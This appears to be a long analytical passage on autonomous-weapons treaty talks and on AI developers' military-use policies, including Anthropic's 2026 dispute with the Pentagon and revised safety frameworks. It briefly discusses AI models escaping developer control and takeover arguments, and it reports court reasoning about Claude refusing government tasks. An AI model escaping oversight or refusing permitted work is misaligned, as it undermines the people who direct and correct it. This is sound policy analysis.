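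Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) names Ukraine as a place where armies are deploying autonomous weapons. But in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists acknowledged that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select instances. This admission is fairly credible because campaigners for a ban have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread. An earlier suspected case was in Libya, where UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones with this ability had hunted retreating fighters in 2020.

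Jamming gives both armies a reason to keep making drones more autonomous. Once drones can follow a marked target by themselves, defenders do better to jam them earlier, before the pilot has found a target to mark. Attackers then need drones that can find targets by themselves. Much of the equipment is the same, because a camera and a cheap chip that can follow a tank can often also recognize one with the right software. The remaining difference may be whether a person has to confirm the target.

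Since 2024 both sides have also avoided jamming by flying drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control to the end of the flight. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its wide use shows that jamming does not force an army to let machines choose their targets.

### Ukraine's case for autonomy

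Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, and its officials want machines to take risks in place of soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who founded the IT Army, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only robots and drones.

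This argument is strong for uncrewed weapons but much weaker for weapons that choose their own targets. People controlled the machines near Kharkiv from a distance, and that distance was mostly what protected them. Autonomy helps when jamming would defeat remote control or when there are too few pilots. A drone that needs less guidance may also let its crew work further from the Russian drones that target pilots near the front.

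Ukraine's supporters also argue that autonomous drones can be more precise. This is convincing when a person has chosen the target, because a drone that keeps tracking a tank after its link fails is less likely to crash into a house. It is much less certain when software chooses the target. Software can recognize a tank in an open field fairly easily, but it is harder to tell a soldier from a farmer, or to notice that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

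Human control does not guarantee decent behaviour, though. UN investigators found in 2025 that Russian drone pilots, watching clear video, had repeatedly attacked civilians in and around Kherson. A machine restricted to attacking armoured vehicles would have spared many of those people. But an army can give a machine broader instructions, and if the machine kills the wrong people, it may be hard to establish who is responsible.

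President Zelensky has defended Ukraine's drones while calling for limits. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that the world needed rules for AI in weapons, and that this was as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. His position is consistent, because a country can want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to give up a weapon alone while its enemy is using it.

### Votes at the United Nations

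Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. As Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it, the ban would cover weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if people kept meaningful control over them. Under such a treaty, a drone that selected soldiers as targets on its own would be illegal, but one that selected tanks might be legal if there were limits on where and how long it could search.

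The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems every year since 2023. The totals come from the records for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions, all titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
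| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finishing draft elements of an agreement in Geneva |

The rise in votes in favour in 2024 came mostly from higher attendance, although Human Rights Watch took it as a sign of growing support. Twenty-six states missed the 2023 vote, held three days before Christmas, and only nine missed the 2024 vote. Among the states that voted, 91 percent were in favour in 2023, 90 percent in 2024 and 93 percent in 2025.

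Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained on the 2024 resolution. None of them had abstained or voted against the 2023 one. Ukraine and its closest supporters seem to have backed away from a rule together, as one would expect with a sympathetic defender. But the 2024 resolution also added talks in New York to those in Geneva, and a government could have disliked the new forum without objecting to limits on the weapons. All six also had reason to fear Russia whatever Ukraine did.

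None of these resolutions ordered treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch attributes the 2024 resolution's failure to do so to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. Russia voted against that resolution, which the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) said pursued an "unacceptable goal". In 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing two broader resolutions, one on military AI and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

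### The Geneva talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Human Rights Watch says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly used this power to stop negotiations on a binding agreement.

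Support for negotiations still grew. The peace organization WILPF counted just over 40 states in favour at the start of a March 2026 session and more than 70 by the end. In early September, an expert group adopted its final report by consensus after three years of work.

The group also had to define the weapons it was discussing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose its targets from within a category, but not if the people carrying out the attack have already picked out a particular group, such as one formation of vehicles. On that reading, a drone that looks for any tank is autonomous, but most of Ukraine's AI drones are not, because a pilot picks the tank. The chair added that the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a drone with a target-choosing mode might count even if its pilots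 seldom used the mode.

Such a rule would be hard to check. An inspector can count and weigh the bomblets in a shell, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't. A soldier could perhaps turn one into the other with a software update. Some AI developers forbid customers to use their models in weapons, but a drone's recognition software doesn't need those models and is small enough to run on board.

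The decisive conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, while others preferred to finish by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes The Guardian's reporting, says that European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran all supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Some of that support was weak. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) records that France and Germany joined a call in October for a mandate to negotiate, but at the conference they were among those arguing for a non-binding agreement.

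Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text still included a proposal at around two in the morning on the last night to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target of 2028. Løvold, who works for an organization that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Although the United States did not want binding rules, diplomats told The Guardian that it had looked for wording everyone could accept, while Russia had filibustered.

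### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

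Voice of America noted that month that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. A soldier who launches a drone and lets it hunt for tanks is "involved" in the attack, so an agreement in those words might permit every drone now flying in Ukraine. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account.

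### Whether a ban would have failed anyway

Sympathy for Ukraine explains very little of what happened in Geneva. The major military powers had been blocking negotiations for years before the 2022 invasion, and a Pentagon directive from 2012 already allowed autonomous weapons under "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia, which did most to stop a mandate in 2026, was not acting out of sympathy for Ukraine, and Ukraine was willing to accept a protocol by then. Support for binding rules rose during the war. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the number of states in favor at about 100 by the end of the conference.

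Ukraine's need for these weapons has probably done more to make them respectable than to stop a treaty. The Pentagon paid for tens of thousands of guidance kits, and manufacturers now advertise their drones as proven in Ukraine. The August briefing by Stop Killer Robots mentions that autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine, but its examples of military AI linked to serious harm to civilians are American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza. That choice might reflect sympathy for Ukraine, or it might reflect the facts, since Ukraine has mostly used these drones against soldiers and vehicles near the front and nobody has documented comparable harm to civilians from them.

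It is hard to tell how much of this growing acceptance comes from sympathy for Ukraine's cause, because armies copy weapons that work and would have studied these drones closely even if only Russia had built them. A better test would be whether governments that dislike Ukraine have become more relaxed about autonomy as quickly as its friends have. Türkiye is on good terms with both sides, and its delegation told the September meeting that the group's work should not lead to a binding agreement. But Türkiye exports drones and had also abstained in 2023, so its position is weak evidence of the war's effect.

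Sympathy could matter more from now on. Løvold argues that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as Canada and its partners did with landmines in 1996. Neither Russia nor the United States could veto a treaty made that way, so its reach would depend on which other states signed. Ukraine would have to decide whether to give up a weapon that Russia was keeping. Four of the five countries that abstained with Ukraine in 2024 have since left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, and they would probably be among the hardest to persuade.

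## AI developers' commitments under pressure, 2024 to 2026

Governments left Geneva in November 2026 without agreeing to binding limits on autonomous weapons, so some of the most explicit limits on military AI are still in companies' own terms. AI developers have made two main kinds of commitment. A use restriction forbids customers from using a model for certain purposes, such as designing weapons. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and may commit the developer to stopping if the safeguards aren't ready.

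A government can ask a developer to lift a use restriction, much as Ukraine asked its partners for cluster shells. But developers themselves are usually the ones who want exceptions to their safety frameworks, arguing that a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead.

### OpenAI and Google drop their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January the company replaced this with a shorter rule against using its services to harm people. The new rule still gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm but no longer mentioned the military.

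OpenAI removed its ban on military work, explaining that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and that some national security work fitted its mission. Its main example was a defensive project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software from hackers. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, an American weapons maker, improve systems that defend against drones, which it presented as protecting American personnel. OpenAI still had a ban on weapons, but it read that ban as allowing defence against drones.

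Google wrote its pledge in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the whole list of applications it had said it would not pursue. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

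Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

This was an appeal to a sympathetic party, but it does not explain the timing. The United States was also a democracy in 2018, when Google wrote its pledge largely in response to an American military programme. By 2025 Google had serious competitors in AI that were courting the Pentagon. Google had also become tougher on protest, firing about 50 employees in 2024 after demonstrations against its cloud contract with Israel. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth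 up to $200 million each. Commercial pressure explains the change at least as well as concern for democracy.

Under the same pressure, Meta kept the ban on military use in the terms for its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to allied countries. Meta's exception explicitly depends on who the user is, whereas OpenAI and Google loosened their wording for everyone.

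### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had also loosened its rules. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it still forbade malicious cyber operations and weapons design. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations too, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Two limits remained in the terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

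In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the weapons use. A better model could remove the second objection, so the limit on weapons was less of a moral prohibition than people often assume.

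The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, about Claude's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a Pentagon memorandum that said the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

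On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable.

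Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

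### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

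On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Much of the difference comes from how the two laws define a supply chain risk.

| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, military procurement | Section 4713, procurement by federal agencies |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
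| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the definition under the second law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

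Lin had stressed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The appeals judges replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Anthropic can therefore count as a risk under the other law without being one under that law. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin ruled against the much wider measures, including Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

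The definitions explain only part of the disagreement between the two courts. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's criticism, while the appeals court concluded that it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The courts were reviewing different decisions, but the same officials made both in the same week.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the buyer disliked. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in *Lawfare*, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose.

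On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because the full court has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

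### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon had a serious argument about democracy behind the supply chain label, which drew most of the criticism. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance or weapon, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives, who also know far less than the government about the threats it faces. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes this case, arguing that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It adds that any supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates an operational risk, even without intending sabotage.

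People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to those of a supplier with different values, such as one that forbade the Pentagon to use its models to help Ukraine or defend Taiwan. A government that had built its systems around that company's model would then have to persuade a few executives or rebuild the systems during a crisis. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

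This is a good argument for not buying Claude, and Anthropic never claimed that the Pentagon had to buy it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. It is less clear whether the Pentagon needed to go further. The appeals court accepted that so many contractors used Claude in their work that examining each use separately would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty". That may justify removing Claude from all military work, but it does not justify telling a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude in its payroll department.

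"All lawful uses" is a looser limit than it sounds. Pentagon policy already permitted autonomous weapons, subject to human judgment, and the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. The phrase therefore works like a self-judged exception. But Anthropic's limits were self-judged too, because the company decided what counted as mass surveillance, and no voter or court had approved its definition.

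Trump and Hegseth presented the military as the sympathetic party, saying that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk. Many people who might have been expected to agree instead filed briefs for Anthropic, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The appeals court's opinion lists fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Few people who cared about the two limits thought the Pentagon's cause exempted it from them. The dispute is therefore a better test of whether a commitment can survive coercion than of whether it can survive sympathy for the party seeking an exemption.

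### What the Pentagon did without Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on the day Trump banned Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three prohibited uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

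The Pentagon's complaint about suppliers with vetoes makes little sense if it accepted the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. Critics concluded that OpenAI's limits must be weaker. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's assurance about mass surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) noted that the company offered no proof.

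OpenAI said in published answers to questions, quoted by the blogger drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent*, that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later government could not escape the contract's limits by loosening those laws. But Amodei was worried about surveillance that existing law already allows, and tying the contract to today's laws does not prevent it.

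In September, Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) raised further doubts by revealing contract documents that called for an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew this confirmation a few hours later. The Pentagon says that no contract now in force contains the phrase.

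Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the American military. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Months earlier, soldiers using Maven, the programme that Google's employees had protested against in 2018, had switched from Claude to models from OpenAI and xAI. Google's refusal had not stopped Maven either, because Palantir and others carried on the work.

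Michael said that users preferred the new models, though his position made it hard to say otherwise. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official attributed the difference more to features missing from the government systems than to the models. At most, the refusal caused a few months of disruption and perhaps some loss of quality.

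Nobody outside the government can tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented the two uses it objected to. The Pentagon may never have wanted to use Claude for them. If it did, it would now have to persuade OpenAI, which says it has similar limits, or xAI to allow them. Michael said that relying on a single model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake. A buyer with several suppliers loses little when one refuses, so a use restriction can keep a capability from a government only if all the capable developers impose it.

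The designation makes such agreement less likely, because other companies can see the consequences Anthropic faced for keeping its two limits. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Some of the consequences for Anthropic have since eased. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", but Michael, a top Pentagon official, said the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

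### When a rival goes ahead

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework that dropped its best-known promise. Since 2023 the company had said it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It now said it would not necessarily pause alone. Anthropic gave up this commitment because of its competitors, while it was resisting the US government over a different one. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a revision of that kind would have begun well before Hegseth's ultimatum.

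Safety frameworks had contained exceptions for this situation from early on.

| Framework | What the developer may do if others go ahead |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its own adoption of the measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
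| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reduce safeguards, if it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue, unless it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

The 2023 clause resembles Walzer's supreme emergency. Anthropic imagined a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if AI would help in the defence. A year later, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, if its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

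OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Its first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI attached more conditions than Anthropic had, but it judges for itself whether it has met them. Unlike a government in Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, it also faces no penalty for using the exception. And because OpenAI only has to stay somewhat safer than the rival, the least careful developer with a comparable model could set the standard for everyone else.

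The reasoning about small increments works for some dangers but not for others. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model offering the same instructions adds little danger. But suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and each poorly guarded model has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that way in a given year. With five such models, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.6 percent. Each company could call its own contribution small, yet a catastrophe would be almost five times as likely as with one model.

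No developer appears to have announced that it was using one of these clauses. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a new model would help people make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its framework required. OpenAI did much the same that July. Both companies kept their promises, but in these cases that meant adding filters and better security, a far smaller burden than stopping.

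Anthropic then changed its promise to stop without having invoked the exception. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on risk. Lithuania similarly left the ban on cluster munitions before it needed to break it. Changing a rule openly is more honest than straining to reinterpret it, and it lets outsiders object. But it also shows that a promise to pause does little to bind a company that is free to rewrite it.

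### The argument for a careful lead

A more general argument underlies these clauses and Google's statement about democracies. Its proponents believe that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one developer does. They expect the leader to gain a large military and economic advantage, so it matters greatly who leads. A commitment that slows only the careful party may then make the world less safe.

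Amodei applied the argument to states in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, secure its chip supply and deny chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei called this an "entente" and hoped autocracies would eventually have more to gain by joining than by competing.

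Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a related argument that June in "Situational Awareness". He thought that racing now to build a comfortable lead over China would give the United States room to slow down later, at the most dangerous moments, and that a lead of a few months would not.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei within weeks, calling the entente a delusion. He argued that if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, a democracy that builds one first wins nothing, because the AI will be in charge. Amodei could answer that democracies would use their lead to work out how to control such a system. That depends on whether the lead is long enough and whether the leader is willing to give it up to do this work.

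Another objection is that the more important a lead in AI is, the harder it is to hold safely. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" that if superintelligent AI would give its owner decisive power, rivals have strong reason to stop the leader by force before the technology is built. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang likewise expect, in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

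"Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a simple model that helps to show where the two sides disagree. Each team racing to build AI has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

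When two teams know each other's capability, the most care the leader can take is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it takes more, the other team gains by taking less care and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises that chance to 40 percent.

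The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety, but it also suggests that reducing hostility improves safety just as much. A government that tells its public that the other side's victory would be a catastrophe is likely to increase hostility. Racing also does not reliably produce a lead, because the gap stays the same if both teams speed up equally. Real races have more than two teams and no single finishing line, so the model's numbers are only illustrations.

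Amodei's position shows that one can want democracies to lead without exempting them from limits. In a January 2026 essay, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". A month later he refused to drop two limits on the U.S. military's use of Claude, although the United States was the country he most wanted to lead. But he accepted much the same argument from necessity when the careful party was his own company, since Anthropic's new framework let it continue development if its rivals did. One important difference is that without the two limits, the Pentagon could have turned Claude against Americans, while a pause by Anthropic might have left the field to less careful developers. Even so, Anthropic has a large commercial interest in concluding that it should not pause.

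People also disagree about which laboratory is the careful one. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI over its handling of safety and founded Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each group distrusted the existing leader and added another competitor.

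OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it has continued to compete with every other project.
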